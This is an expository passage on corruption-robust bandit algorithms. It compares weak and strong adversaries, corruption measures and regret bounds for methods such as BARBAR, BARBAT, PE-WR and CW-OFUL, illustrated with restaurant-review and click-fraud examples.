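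A learner that knows the budget can avoid the factor K in the corruption term by diluting the corruption. Gupta and colleagues do this by running elimination in epochs and lengthening each epoch with extra pulls of the current leading arm. These pulls dilute the corruption of every arm, including those the learner rarely tries. They add little regret because an arm that still leads after careful comparison is either the best or nearly as good.

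For example, suppose one restaurant has a mean of 0.6, nine have a mean of 0.5, and the budget is 5,000. Ignoring constants, an epoch of C∞/Δ = 50,000 rounds is enough to keep the shift of every average within 0.1. The learner needs about 1,382 pulls of each restaurant to allow for chance and can give the remaining rounds to the leader. Even if every round of the epoch went to a worse restaurant, the regret would be 5,000, which is C∞. Elimination with widened intervals doesn't rely on dilution, so it has to pull each of the nine worse restaurants about 50,000 times, for a regret of 45,000.

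Up to logarithmic factors, the regret of Gupta and colleagues' version is of order

C∞ + Σ 1/Δ(a),

where the sum runs over the worse arms. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* lists a bound of the same form for Tsallis-INF, which also has no factor K in front of C∞.

### Why dilution fails against a strong adversary

The second step of the proof requires the adversary to choose c before the learner draws its arm. A strong adversary can set c to zero whenever the learner pulls another arm, so all of its corruption affects rewards the learner observes. The arm's average can then shift by as much as C/n instead of C∞/N_m, making the shift 1/q times as large for the same budget. In the epoch of 10,000 rounds, a strong adversary needs 100 units of corruption to lower A's average to 0.5, and about 600 to lower it to zero.

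Extra pulls of the leader no longer help either. If the best of the ten restaurants is not the leader, the learner pulls it about 1,382 times in an epoch of 50,000 rounds. The strong adversary can corrupt only those rounds, lowering the reward by 0.1 each time to hide the gap. This uses about 138 units of its budget of 5,000.

Algorithms that divide each reward by the probability of the chosen action, such as Exp3 and Tsallis-INF, have the same weakness. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* describes a strong adversary that corrupts the reward only when the learner draws a rare action, whose reward carries a large weight. If the probability is 1/1,000, changing one observed reward by 1 shifts the action's estimated total reward by 1,000. To get the same expected shift, a weak adversary must plan the change in 1,000 rounds with that probability,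 which uses 1,000 units of corruption.

Wang and colleagues compare how much corruption the two adversaries need to keep a learner away from the best arm for a whole run. In the running example, suppose the adversary turns a third of A's good reviews into bad ones, so that A's mean appears to be 0.4, while B's is 0.5. An ordinary bandit algorithm then treats A as the worse arm and tries it about 1,382 times in a million rounds, ignoring constants. The strong adversary uses an average of 0.2 units of corruption on each of these pulls, or about 276 in total. The weak adversary never knows when the learner will try A, so it has to prepare the same change in every round, which takes about 200,000 units. In both cases, the learner's regret is almost 100,000.

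### Hiding the best of ten arms

Even a learner that knows the budget and prepares for the attack has more regret against a strong adversary. For example, a bandit might have ten arms, one that always gives a reward of 1 and nine that always give 0. The learner knows this, but not which arm is good. The adversary has a budget of 1,000 and changes the good arm's reward to 0 each time the learner pulls it, until the budget runs out.

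The learner sees only zeros until it has pulled the good arm 1,001 times. Whatever order it chooses, the good arm is equally likely to be in any position, from first to tenth, among the arms reaching 1,000 pulls. On average, 4.5 of the nine bad arms reach 1,000 pulls before the good arm does. The learner therefore spends an average of at least about 4.5 × 1,000 = 4,500 pulls on bad arms, each with a regret of 1. In general, this minimum is about (K − 1)C/2. Pulling one arm 1,001 times before moving to the next achieves this average, whereas cycling through the arms one pull at a time spends about 9,000 pulls on bad arms.

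A weak adversary with the same budget can hide the good arm from a randomizing learner for only 1,000 rounds, because it uses 1 unit of its budget every round, even when the learner pulls a bad arm. A learner that picks arms at random during those rounds loses about 900.

Wang and colleagues prove the lower bound for a good arm with a reward of any size ε. A smaller ε lets the adversary hide that reward on more pulls, up to C/ε, but each pull of another arm then adds only ε to the regret, so ε cancels. In their slightly different count, at least half of the arms have been pulled at most C/ε times after (C/ε)·(K/2) rounds, and the good arm may be any of them. For ten arms and a budget of 1,000, this gives a regret of 4,000. So if the run is longer than KC rounds, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order KC against every strong adversary.

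Elimination with widened intervals achieves this order because its extra margin is set as if the learner sees every unit of corruption. Wang and colleagues prove a regret bound for it of order Σ log T/Δ(a) + KC, which holds against both adversaries. The earlier limit of about 10,960 for the two restaurants and a budget of 1,000 also holds against both.

Randomized algorithms can also work if their protection doesn't depend on the randomness. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each arm's mean, draws a value from each, and pulls the arm with the highest value. Xu and colleagues make it robust by adding C/(k + 1) to the centre of an arm's distribution after k pulls, which offsets the most the adversary could have lowered the arm's average reward. In the running example, with a budget of 1,000, the bonus for B falls to the size of the gap after about 10,000 pulls. By then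 B has added 1,000 to the regret, and each further bad arm would add a similar amount. Their regret bound is of order √(KT log K) + KC.

The factor K also appears against a weak adversary if the learner is deterministic. The adversary can then predict the next arm and corrupt only its reward, so C∞ equals C, as in the early attack on Successive Elimination. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* uses this argument to prove that deterministic algorithms for linear bandits can't benefit from facing a weak adversary. In that setting, randomizing saves a factor of √d instead of K.

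With two arms, seeing the action hardly helps the adversary against a learner that can't tell the arms apart. To make both restaurants appear to have a mean of 0.55, a strong adversary changes a twelfth of A's good reviews and a tenth of B's bad ones. This uses 0.05 units per round on average, whichever arm the learner pulls. A budget of 1,000 lasts 20,000 rounds, the same as with the weak adversary's swaps.

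### When the true rewards are adversarial too

So far, each arm's true rewards have followed a fixed distribution. *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions* (Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. An adversary sets all the true rewards before the run, and a separate attacker with a limited budget sees each pull and may then change the reward. In one of the paper's examples, a network has to choose a path for its data. The delays vary in ways that no fixed distribution describes, and an attacker who detects packets on the chosen path floods it with dummy traffic.

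Yang and colleagues compare the best arm's true total with the total the learner receives after corruption. This differs from the four earlier definitions of regret, but it is within C of regret in true rewards, so their bound holds for both up to constants. This mixed definition suits the network, where the attack causes real delays. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions* (2020) thought it more natural to corrupt only what the learner observes.

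Their algorithm, ExpRb, modifies Exp3. If the learner pulls an arm with probability p, the attacker can shift the arm's estimated total by 1/p for each unit of budget. The attacker does the most damage when p is lowest, and can then take C/p from the estimate. ExpRb adds enough to cover this. For each arm it keeps a record p_low of the lowest probability at which it has pulled the arm, starting from 1. When it pulls the arm at a new low p, it adds

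δ = min{C(1 − p/p_low), 1}

to the observed reward before dividing by p. With a budget of 10, a fall from 0.5 to 0.49 gives δ = 0.2, which raises the estimated total by 0.2/0.49, or about 0.41.

Without the cap of 1, each addition raises the estimate by C(1/p − 1/p_low). The intermediate terms cancel in the sum, leaving C/p − C for the lowest p reached, which is nearly everything the attacker could have taken away. The cap exists because the attacker can't change a single reward by more than 1. When it applies, ExpRb lowers p_low only part of the way to p, so later pulls can add more.

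The additions also make bad arms look better, which increases regret. For one arm, the values of δ add up to at most C log(1/p_min), where p_min is the lowest probability the algorithm allows. ExpRb protects every arm, so the bound on the total is K times as large. With two arms, a million rounds and C = 100, the total is at most about 1,490. The regret is of order √(KT log K) + KC log T, and the algorithm requires C as an input.

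According to *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, the factor K is again unavoidable, although standard algorithms for adversarial bandits avoid it against a weak adversary. The table below compares the best known orders of regret in true rewards for a known budget, omitting constants and some logarithms.

| True rewards | Weak adversary | Strong adversary |
|---|---|---|
| From fixed distributions | Σ log T/Δ(a) + C∞ | Σ log T/Δ(a) + KC |
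| Adversarial | √(KT) + C∞ | √(KT) + KC |

### Which protocol fits click fraud and fake reviews?

Papers on both protocols cite click fraud and fake reviews as motivation. Xu and colleagues consider the strong protocol more realistic for recommender systems, because a malicious user sees the recommendation before giving feedback. Fake reviews seem to be a real example of such an attack, although one reviewer of Yang and colleagues' paper found it hard to think of any. For instance, someone hired to harm restaurant A can ask the website for a recommendation, then write a bad review if it suggests A and an honest one if it suggests B.

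Building work next to restaurant A fits the weak protocol better, because it spoils A's meals for a month whether or not the website sends anyone there. A website that randomizes will send some diners elsewhere during that month, so it will receive only part of the misleading feedback.

Click fraud is harder to classify. A bot that searches for a product sees which advertisement the platform displays before it decides whether to click, so it knows what a strong adversary knows. But because the protocols are equivalent, the right measure depends on what limits the bot. If its operator can run only 1,000 searches, every search counts toward that limit, whichever advertisement appears. When the platform shows the rival's advertisement in a tenth of searches, only about 100 of the 1,000 do any harm. The corruption is diluted just as in the weak model, and C∞ describes the operator's limit better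 than C. If the operator instead must limit suspicious results to avoid an investigation, only the falsified results count, and C is the better measure.

Whether the adversary sees the action first matters most when a platform has many options. Suppose a platform has 10,000 advertisements, only one of which attracts clicks, and the attacker has a budget of 100. By the hidden-arm argument, a strong adversary makes the platform waste about 500,000 of a million rounds on average. A weak adversary can hide the good advertisement from a randomizing platform for 100 rounds.

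## What is lost when the budget is unknown?

An algorithm that widens its confidence intervals needs an assumed corruption budget, and a website rarely has a good basis for choosing one. Wang and colleagues note that such an algorithm keeps its guarantee if the actual corruption is at most the assumed budget, but may suffer linear regret if it is higher. Other algorithms do not need to know the budget, and against a weak adversary their guarantees are only slightly worse, mostly by logarithmic factors. But a strong adversary with a budget of order √T can ruin any algorithm whose regret on genuine feedback is close to the best possible.

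### One layer for every possible budget

The two-copy elimination algorithm needs the budget as an input because it uses its slow copy with probability 1/C∞. Lykouris and colleagues remove this requirement by running about log₂ T copies, or layers, in parallel. In each round, the learner picks layer ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ and gives the small remaining probability to layer 1. A run of a million rounds has 20 layers. The learner uses layer 1 in about half of those rounds and layer 10 in about one of every 1,024.

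If a weak adversary has a budget of 1,000, layer 10 and the slower layers receive as little corruption as the slow copy did, but the faster layers may drop the wrong arm. The learner doesn't know which layers it can trust, but it doesn't need to, because a layer that drops an arm also removes that arm from every faster layer. Suppose layer 3 has dropped A by mistake and layer 10 later drops B. Layer 3 then has no arms left, so whenever the learner picks layer 3, it pulls an arm from the fastest layer that still has one.

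As with two copies, the learner may pull B in almost every round until a trustworthy layer drops it, so the regret bound is again multiplicative. With probability 1 − δ, it is at most of order

Σ (K C∞ log(KT/δ) + log T)/Δ(a) · log(KT/δ),

where the sum runs over the worse arms. Ignoring constants and the factor K, a budget of 10 allows about 22,000 pulls of B in the running example, because layer 4 acts in one of 16 rounds and needs 1,382 pulls. The regret is then about 2,200.

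The layers also increase regret when all feedback is genuine, because each needs its own evidence that B is worse. When a fast layer drops B, the slower ones can still pull it. By the same rough count, the eight fastest layers pull B 1,382 times each, and the other layers pull it about 2,000 times in total before the run ends. That gives a regret of about 1,300, compared with 138 for a single layer.

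Lykouris and colleagues also refine the bound by counting corruption separately for each arm. The bound on an arm's contribution to the regret then depends only on the corruption of that arm and of the best arm, because the proof compares only those two. For example, fake praise for one of nine bad restaurants doesn't raise the bound on regret from the other eight.

### BARBAR

Gupta and colleagues replaced the multiplicative bound with an additive one. Their algorithm, BARBAR ("Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse"), never drops an arm. It keeps an estimated gap Δ̂ for each arm, starting at 1, and pulls arms with large estimated gaps less often. Epoch m has five steps.

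1. The learner plans n_i = λ/Δ̂_i² pulls of each arm i. The number λ is a constant times log((K/δ) log T), and the epoch lasts for N_m = Σ n_i rounds.
2. In each round of the epoch, it draws arm i with probability n_i/N_m.
3. At the end, it divides the total reward observed from each arm by n_i to get an average r_i.
4. It takes the largest value of r_i − Δ̂_i/16 as a cautious estimate r* of the best mean.
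5. The new estimated gap of arm i is r* − r_i, or 2^−m if that is larger.

If the observed averages equal the true means of the two restaurants, the planned pulls develop as follows.

| Epoch | Pulls of A | Pulls of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | λ | λ |
| 2 | 4λ | 4λ |
| 3 | 16λ | 16λ |
| 4 | 64λ | 64λ |
| 5 | 256λ | 118λ |
| 6 | 1,024λ | 108λ |
| 7 | 4,096λ | 104λ |

The number of times A is pulled quadruples every epoch, while the number for B settles near λ/Δ² = 100λ. B gets this many pulls in each of about log T epochs, so the regret without corruption is of order λ log T/Δ. An elimination algorithm would give B this many pulls only once.

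The repeated pulls let the learner recover from an attack that would make an elimination algorithm drop A permanently. Suppose a weak adversary makes A show only zeros throughout epoch 5. This uses about 224λ units of its budget, because A would have shown a 1 in 60 percent of the 374λ rounds. The estimated gap of A rises to 0.49, so epoch 6 has only 4λ pulls of A and 1,024λ pulls of B, and the pulls of B add about 102λ to the regret. But the pulls of A in epoch 6 are uncorrupted, and BARBAR uses only the latest epoch's data. A therefore looks best again at the end of epoch 6, and epoch 7 has 4,096λ pulls of A and about 209λ of B.

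To repeat the attack in epoch 7, the adversary would need more than ten times as much corruption. In the proof, the effect of one epoch's corruption on the estimated gaps shrinks by a factor of 8 per epoch, while the number of pulls grows by a factor of 4. The resulting regret therefore halves from epoch to epoch, and its sum is of order C∞ for each arm. The full bound is of order

K C∞ + Σ (log T/Δ(a)) · log((K/δ) log T).

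BARBAR's constants are too large for the running example. It sets λ = 1024 ln((8K/δ) log₂ T), which is about 10,600 for δ = 0.01. The first three epochs then take 446,000 rounds, and the run ends during the fourth. The learner chooses between A and B with equal probability throughout and loses about 50,000, even if every review is genuine.

### Removing the factor K

BARBAR can actually incur the factor K in its corruption term, as an example from Gupta and colleagues shows. One arm always pays 1 and the other K − 1 arms always pay 0. After several epochs without corruption, almost all pulls go to the good arm, and epoch m lasts about λ4^(m−1) rounds. The adversary then makes the good arm show 0 throughout one such epoch, which uses C∞ ≈ λ4^(m−1). All arms look equally good at the end, so BARBAR allocates λ4^m pulls to each, or about 4C∞. The next epoch lasts about 4KC∞ rounds and adds 4(K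 − 1)C∞ to the regret, which is 36 times the budget when there are ten arms.

Gupta and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could avoid this without extra information, but they found several kinds of information that suffice:

- If the learner knows that all the corruption comes at the start, it can run ordinary elimination and begin afresh at rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on. False reviews in the first 1,000 rounds then have no effect after the restart at round 1,024.
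- If it knows the smallest gap Δ, it can pull every arm except the previous epoch's winner a fixed λ/Δ² times per epoch, so corruption can't increase those pulls.
- If it knows the best arm's mean, it can measure every gap against that mean. In the example above, it knows that some arm pays 1, so an epoch of zeros doesn't make the zero arms look good.

*A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* removed the factor without such information. Its algorithm, BARBAT, fixes the length of epoch m at about Kλ4^(m−1), the maximum length of that epoch in BARBAR. An adversary then needs K times as much corruption to hide the good arm for a whole epoch, and the next epoch is only about four times as long as the adversary's budget. The additional rounds add little regret if the algorithm uses them to pull the arm that looks best.

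BARBAT's corruption term is of order C∞, and the fixed epoch lengths add a term of order K log²(1/Δ)/Δ, which doesn't grow with T. For the two restaurants, this added term is about 106, ignoring constants. The BARBAT paper compares its result with a bound of order C∞ + K log² T/Δ from concurrent work by Ghaffari and colleagues. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Liu, Li and Li for a similar bound. Tsallis-INF, which doesn't need to know the budget either, also has no factor K in front of C∞. Against a weak adversary, not knowing the budget therefore worsens the bound by at most logarithmic factors.

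### Why no algorithm can do the same against a strong adversary

The layers and BARBAR both rely on the adversary not knowing the next action. For example, if the fast layers have dropped A, only slow layers still pull it. A strong adversary that sees A pulled then knows a slow layer pulled it, and can falsify exactly those rewards. Randomizing more cleverly wouldn't help, because the same kind of attack works against every algorithm that does well on uncorrupted feedback.

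Suppose an algorithm guarantees an expected regret of at most 1,400 when nothing is corrupted, which is about √(KT) for K = 2 arms and T = 1,000,000 rounds. If arm A's true mean were 0.4 and arm B's were 0.5, each pull of A would add 0.1 to the regret, so the algorithm would pull A at most 14,000 times on average.

In fact A's mean is 0.6, and the adversary makes it look like 0.4 with the earlier attack, which falsifies a third of A's good reviews. The learner gets the same feedback as it would if A's mean were 0.4, so it pulls A at most 14,000 times on average. The adversary uses 0.2 units on each of these pulls, or at most about 2,800 in total. The learner pulls B in the remaining rounds, at least 986,000 on average, and loses at least about 98,600.

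An algorithm with regret R on genuine feedback pulls the seemingly worse arm at most R/Δ times. Falsifying each of those pulls uses 2Δ of the budget, so a budget of 2R is enough to falsify them all. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) proves this with noiseless rewards. One arm gives a reward of 1/4, and the other truly gives 3/8 but appears to give 1/8. Only the learner can be random, so the budget of 2R holds exactly and not only on average. If R is at most T/16, the learner pulls the wrong arm in at least half of all rounds.

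A learner given the budget of 2,800 can defend itself by trying A for longer, since thousands of A's bad reviews may be fake. Its regret is then above 1,400 even if every review is genuine. Without a known budget, the learner would have to accept such a regret for every budget it is meant to withstand.

The better an algorithm performs on uncorrupted feedback, the less corruption it takes to make it fail, so no algorithm can have a regret bound of the form log T + C^β, however large β is.

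### The trade-off

Suppose an algorithm has a regret bound of order T^α + C^β for some α between 1/2 and 1. Its regret on genuine feedback is then of order T^α, so an attack with C of the same order makes its regret linear in T. The bound has to allow for this. At C = T^α, the second term is T^(αβ), which is of order T or more only if αβ ≥ 1. Hence

β ≥ 1/α.

The same argument applies to multiplicative bounds of the form T^α C^β. At C = T^α, the bound is T^(α+αβ), so β must be at least 1/α − 1.

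The following table shows the smallest additive terms that the argument permits in a million rounds, ignoring constants.

| α | Smallest β | T^α | C^β at C = 100 | C^β at C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2/3 | 3/2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 31,623 |
| 3/4 | 4/3 | 31,623 | 464 | 10,000 |

A designer who accepts more regret on genuine feedback can protect the learner against larger budgets. If regret on genuine feedback must stay at order √T, the learner is protected only against budgets up to about √T, which is 1,000 here.

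Wang and colleagues' algorithm PE-WR achieves the trade-off for α = 1/2. It eliminates arms in phases that double in length and assumes a smaller budget in later phases. With two arms and a million rounds, it assumes a budget of 500 units (√T/K) for about the first 2,000 rounds, then 256, 128, 64 and so on down to 1. While the assumed budget is at least the true one, the learner keeps the best arm with high probability. Once the assumed budget falls below the true one, the learner may drop the best arm, but only if a nearly equal arm remains.

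Suppose the true budget is 100. In the first phase where the algorithm assumes too small a budget, it assumes 64 and pulls each arm 4,096 times. If the adversary gets the best arm dropped in this phase, the proof guarantees that the best remaining arm is worse by at most 2 × (100 − 64)/4,096, or about 0.018. Over the remaining rounds, the loss adds up to at most about 17,000. Restaurant B is 0.1 worse than A, so it could not replace A this way. The loss arises only when arms are closer together.

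The regret of PE-WR is of order √(KT) + KC², up to logarithmic factors. C is squared because a larger budget lets the adversary both shift an average further and attack earlier, when each average is based on fewer pulls. With K = 2, T = 1,000,000 and C = 100, the bound is about 21,400, compared with about 1,600 when the budget is known.

Bogunovic and colleagues had already used decreasing assumed budgets for linear bandits, with a similar penalty of C². In one simulation, they used 50 arms, 40,000 rounds and a budget of 150, and changed some of the constants in their algorithm to make it practical. Its average regret at the end was similar to that of LinUCB and Thompson sampling, two standard algorithms without protection. But in the worst two of ten runs, the standard algorithms' regret kept growing linearly, while the robust algorithm's regret levelled off.

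Wang and colleagues' other algorithm, MS-SE-WR, runs about log₂ T copies of elimination with assumed budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the true budget is 100, the most suitable copy assumes 128. A separate bandit algorithm treats the copies as arms and learns which one performs best. This method is called model selection, and researchers also use it for Markov decision processes. The copies stop eliminating early and have the multiplicative bound described earlier, in which the budget appears under a square root.

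The regret of MS-SE-WR is of order √(KC)·T^(2/3) or KC√T, depending on the algorithm that chooses among the copies. Both match the trade-off for multiplicative bounds. With two arms and C = 100, the bounds are about 141,000 and 200,000, far above PE-WR's. The T^(2/3) bound is smaller than PE-WR's once C exceeds about 370, but by then it is above 270,000.

### Guessing a budget

A simpler option is to run a known-budget algorithm with a fixed guess of the budget. The table below shows how the guess affects elimination with widened intervals in the running example. The regret in the second column assumes that the observed averages are close to the true means. In the last column, a strong adversary sets every review of A to 0 and every review of B to 1 until the learner drops A.

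| Assumed budget | Regret if all reviews are genuine | Corruption needed to get A dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100 | 122 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 455 |
| 1,000 | 4,100 | 2,800 |
| 10,000 | 25,300 | 23,700 |
| 30,000 | 50,000 | 68,900 |

If the learner guesses too low a budget, it may lose almost everything. For example, if it assumes a budget of 1,000, an attack with 2,800 units makes it drop arm A after about 2,500 pulls of each arm, and its regret ends near 100,000. The guarantee fails at 1,001 units, but this attack needs more than that to succeed. BARBAR's performance degrades more gradually against a weak adversary, because its corruption term grows in proportion to C∞.

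If the guess is too high, the learner guards against more corruption than there is. Above an assumed budget of about 21,000, it typically cannot rule out B within a million rounds, so it keeps alternating between the restaurants and loses 50,000 even when every review is genuine.

The usual compromise is to assume a budget near √T. For the hardest gaps, regret of order √(KT) is unavoidable anyway, and this assumption adds only about K√T, which is of the same order when there are few arms. Assuming a much larger budget would increase the order of the regret on genuine feedback. Bogunovic et al. and Wang et al. both cap their assumed budgets near √T, apart from factors such as K and log T. Even a budget of √T increases regret when the gap is easy to detect, as with the two restaurants.

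A fixed guess also compares well with PE-WR. With two arms and an assumed budget of 1,000, the known-budget bound √(KT) + KC is about 3,400 for every true budget up to 1,000. PE-WR's bound is smaller only when the true budget is below T^(1/4), or about 32 units. It is six times the fixed-guess bound at 100 units and gives no guarantee near 1,000.

The trade-off permits this because it applies only to budgets of about T^α. Bogunovic and colleagues left open how much of the C² penalty is unavoidable for budgets between T^(1/4) and √T. For a fixed number of arms, their known-budget algorithm avoids this penalty throughout that range if the learner assumes a budget of √T, because its regret then stays of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

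## How is corruption measured in linear bandits?

Against a strong adversary, the corruption term KC grows with the number of arms, so a platform with 10,000 advertisements has little protection. It can do better if the advertisements share features, such as their topic, length and price range. In a linear bandit, each action a is a list of d known features, and its mean reward is the sum of these features with unknown weights θ:

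μ(a) = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + a_dθ_d.

An ordinary bandit is the special case of a linear bandit in which every arm has its own feature. Restaurants A and B then have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the weights are 0.6 and 0.5. When there are many more actions than features, the learner can estimate the d weights from a few actions and predict the rewards of the others. With K = 10,000 advertisements, d = 100 features and a budget of C = 100, the corruption term falls from order KC = 1,000,000 to order dC = 10,000.

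Shared features also spread the effect of a false observation. Suppose a learner has tried two restaurants with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), but never a third with features (0.5, 0.5). It predicts that the third restaurant's mean is the average of the other two. False reviews that lower the first restaurant's average by 0.2 lower the prediction for the third by 0.1.

The error can also grow as it spreads. If the learner has tried only restaurants with features (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2), it has to estimate the mean for (0, 1) as five times the average for (0.8, 0.2) minus four times the average for (1, 0). An error of 0.1 in the average for (0.8, 0.2) then becomes an error of 0.5 in that estimate. Zhao and colleagues cite an attack by Garcelon and colleagues that makes a linear bandit algorithm choose any action the attacker likes in almost every round, using corruption that grows only logarithmically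 with T.

### Five measures

*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* compares five measures of total corruption from earlier work. Let e_t(a) be the size of the change that the adversary plans for action a in round t. A strong adversary's behaviour can also be written as such a plan. The table defines the measures and gives their values for an attack on the two restaurants. In four of the 100 rounds, the adversary plans to turn a good review of A into a bad one. The learner pulls A in one of those rounds and B in the other three.

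| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| C_ms (uniform misspecification) | T · max_{t,a} e_t(a) | 100 |
| C_sq,∞ | √(T · Σ_t max_a e_t(a)²) | 20 |
| C_sq | √(T · Σ_t e_t(a_t)²) | 10 |
| C∞ | Σ_t max_a e_t(a) | 4 |
| C | Σ_t e_t(a_t) | 1 |

C_ms counts every round as if it were as corrupt as the worst one. It comes from research on rewards that are only approximately linear, where the error is similar in every round. The two root-sum-of-squares measures, C_sq,∞ and C_sq, give large changes in a few rounds more weight than small changes in many. C_sq and C count only the change to the reward of the action the learner takes, while the other three count the worst change in the plan.

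The measures satisfy C ≤ C∞ ≤ C_sq,∞ ≤ C_ms and C ≤ C_sq ≤ C_sq,∞. Either C∞ or C_sq can be the larger of the two. In the example C_sq is larger, but if the learner had pulled B in all four corrupted rounds, C_sq would be 0 and C∞ would still be 4.

All five measures are equal when the adversary corrupts every action by the same amount in every round. If it changed both restaurants' rewards by 0.04 in each of the 100 rounds, every measure would equal 4. The measures differ more when a short attack occurs in a long run. If the same four corrupted rounds occurred in a run of a million, C and C∞ would still be 1 and 4, but C_sq would be 1,000 and C_ms would be 1,000,000.

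The size of a regret bound therefore depends on the corruption measure as well as the factor multiplying it. Before *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, the best known corruption terms were √d·C_sq and dC. Suppose there are 100 features (d = 100) and a million rounds, and the adversary changes the rewards the learner sees by a total of 500 (C = 500). If it spreads the change evenly over the run, C_sq is 500, so √d·C_sq is 5,000 and dC is 50,000. If it instead changes 500 rewards by 1 each, C_sq is about 22,400, so √d·C_sq rises to about 224,000 while dC stays at 50,000.

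### The √d separation

When the weights are fixed and the learner knows the budget, the best possible regret, up to logarithmic factors, is of order

d√T + √d·C∞

against a weak adversary and

d√T + dC

against a strong one. With d = 100 and a budget of 500, the corruption terms are 5,000 and 50,000. Over a million rounds, the ordinary term d√T is 100,000, so neither budget changes the order of the regret. The corruption term overtakes the ordinary one when C exceeds √T, or 1,000, against a strong adversary, and when C∞ exceeds √(dT), or 10,000, against a weak one.

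Bogunovic and colleagues proved that regret on the order of dC is unavoidable against a strong adversary. Their instance has d arms that share no features, so the earlier argument about hiding the best of ten arms applies with K = d. With 100 arms and a corruption budget of 500, regret is at least about 24,750 if the run is long enough.

The lower bound of √d·C∞ for a weak adversary comes from work on misspecification by Lattimore and colleagues. The construction uses far more actions than features. In d dimensions, very many directions can be nearly at right angles to one another, with an overlap of only about 1/√d between any two. Suppose one of these directions is the best action and has reward √d·ε. The overlap is small, so every other action has a reward of about ε or less in size. The adversary changes all those small rewards to 0, which uses at most about ε of its budget per round.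 The learner then can't infer the best action from the other actions' rewards and has to try actions one at a time. If there are many more actions than rounds, it will almost certainly fail to find the best one and lose about √d·ε per round, or √d times the budget in total.

### Sampling from a design

Deterministic algorithms cannot reach the weak-adversary rate, because a weak adversary can predict their next action, which makes C∞ equal to C. This limit applies to many earlier algorithms, including deterministic versions of Bogunovic and colleagues' phased elimination algorithm, which sets how many times to take each action in a phase. That algorithm's proven corruption term is d^(3/2)·C, or 500,000 in the example.

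Yet a deterministic algorithm can achieve √d·C_sq. The two results are compatible because C_sq is large whenever an adversary hides the best of d arms. Hiding it takes at least dC rounds, and the adversary changes the reward by 1 in C of them, so C_sq is at least √(dC·C) = √d·C. The bound √d·C_sq is then at least dC.

*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* reaches the weak-adversary rate with a randomized version of phased elimination. To choose its sampling probabilities, the learner computes the matrix

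G = Σ_a p(a)·aaᵀ,

which describes how well the probabilities p cover each direction. The number aᵀG⁻¹a is large if the learner rarely samples in the direction of a. A G-optimal design is a choice of p that keeps this number at or below d for every remaining action, and one always exists. For d arms with no shared features, it gives each arm a probability of 1/d. For the three restaurants with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), it can alternate at random between the first two and ignore the third.

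Each phase has m rounds and proceeds as follows.

1. The learner computes a G-optimal design for the remaining actions.
2. In every round of the phase, it draws an action from this design.
3. It estimates the weights as θ̂ = (mG)⁻¹ Σ a_t r_t, using only the rewards of this phase.
4. It drops every action whose estimated reward is below the highest estimate by more than 8√(d log(NT/δ)/m) + 2Z/m, where N is the number of actions and δ the permitted probability of failure.
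5. It doubles m for the next phase.

Z is the allowance for corruption, and the learner sets it to √d·C∞ or dC depending on which budget it knows.

The difference between √d and d comes from the third step. If the learner draws action a and sees a reward that is off by c, the estimated reward of action b shifts by cw/m, where w = bᵀG⁻¹a. Under the design, |w| is at most d. A strong adversary can wait for draws with the largest |w|, so it can shift the estimate by up to dC/m. A weak adversary must choose its changes before the draw, so only the average of |w| matters. The average of w² over the design is bᵀG⁻¹b, which is at most d. The average of |w| is therefore at most √d, and the shift is at most √d·C∞/m, apart from random variation in the draws.

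In a phase of 100,000 rounds with d = 100 and a budget of 500, the strong adversary can shift an estimate by 0.5 and the weak one by 0.05. An action that survives the phase is worse than the best by at most a few times this shift plus a margin for random error. The next phase is twice as long, so the corruption adds regret of order Z in each phase, or Z log T in total over about log T phases.

The average size of w can be much smaller than √d. For d arms without shared features, w equals d when the learner draws arm b and 0 otherwise, so its average is 1. This dilution protects randomized algorithms in ordinary bandits. The factor √d appears when the actions overlap, for example when every feature is 1/√d or −1/√d. Then w is typically about √d in size whichever action the learner draws. The adversary can make the shifts add up by planning a positive change for actions with positive w and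 a negative change for the rest.

### Weighting observations by uncertainty

Phased elimination requires the same actions to be available repeatedly, but in a linear contextual bandit the set of actions changes from round to round, because different restaurants are open or a different diner is asking. For this setting, *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives a regret bound of d√T + dC against a strong adversary with a known budget.

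Their algorithm, CW-OFUL, modifies a standard method called OFUL. OFUL fits the weights θ to all past rewards by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights. It also computes how uncertain its estimate for an action x is:

u(x) = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), where Σ = λI + Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ.

The last sum runs over past actions, and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the learner has made n observations in one direction and x is a unit vector in that direction, u(x) is about 1/√n. OFUL chooses the action that maximises estimated reward plus β·u(x), so it favours actions with uncertain reward estimates.

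Without corruption, a β of order √d covers the estimation error. With corruption, the error can grow by as much as Σ |c_i|·u(x_i), where c_i is the change to the reward in round i. Early in the run, u is near 1, so the error can grow by C. The learner could raise β by C to allow for this, but the larger β affects its choices in every round and adds a term of order C√T to the regret. With C = 500 and T = 1,000,000, this term is 500,000 before any factors of d.

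CW-OFUL keeps β small by giving uncertain observations less weight in the regression. The weight of an observation is

w = min{1, α/u(x)},

and each past action enters Σ with its weight. An observation with weight w and uncertainty u now contributes at most |c|·w·u to the error, which is at most α|c|. Total corruption therefore contributes at most αC. With α = √d/C this is √d, so β can stay of order √d whatever the adversary does.

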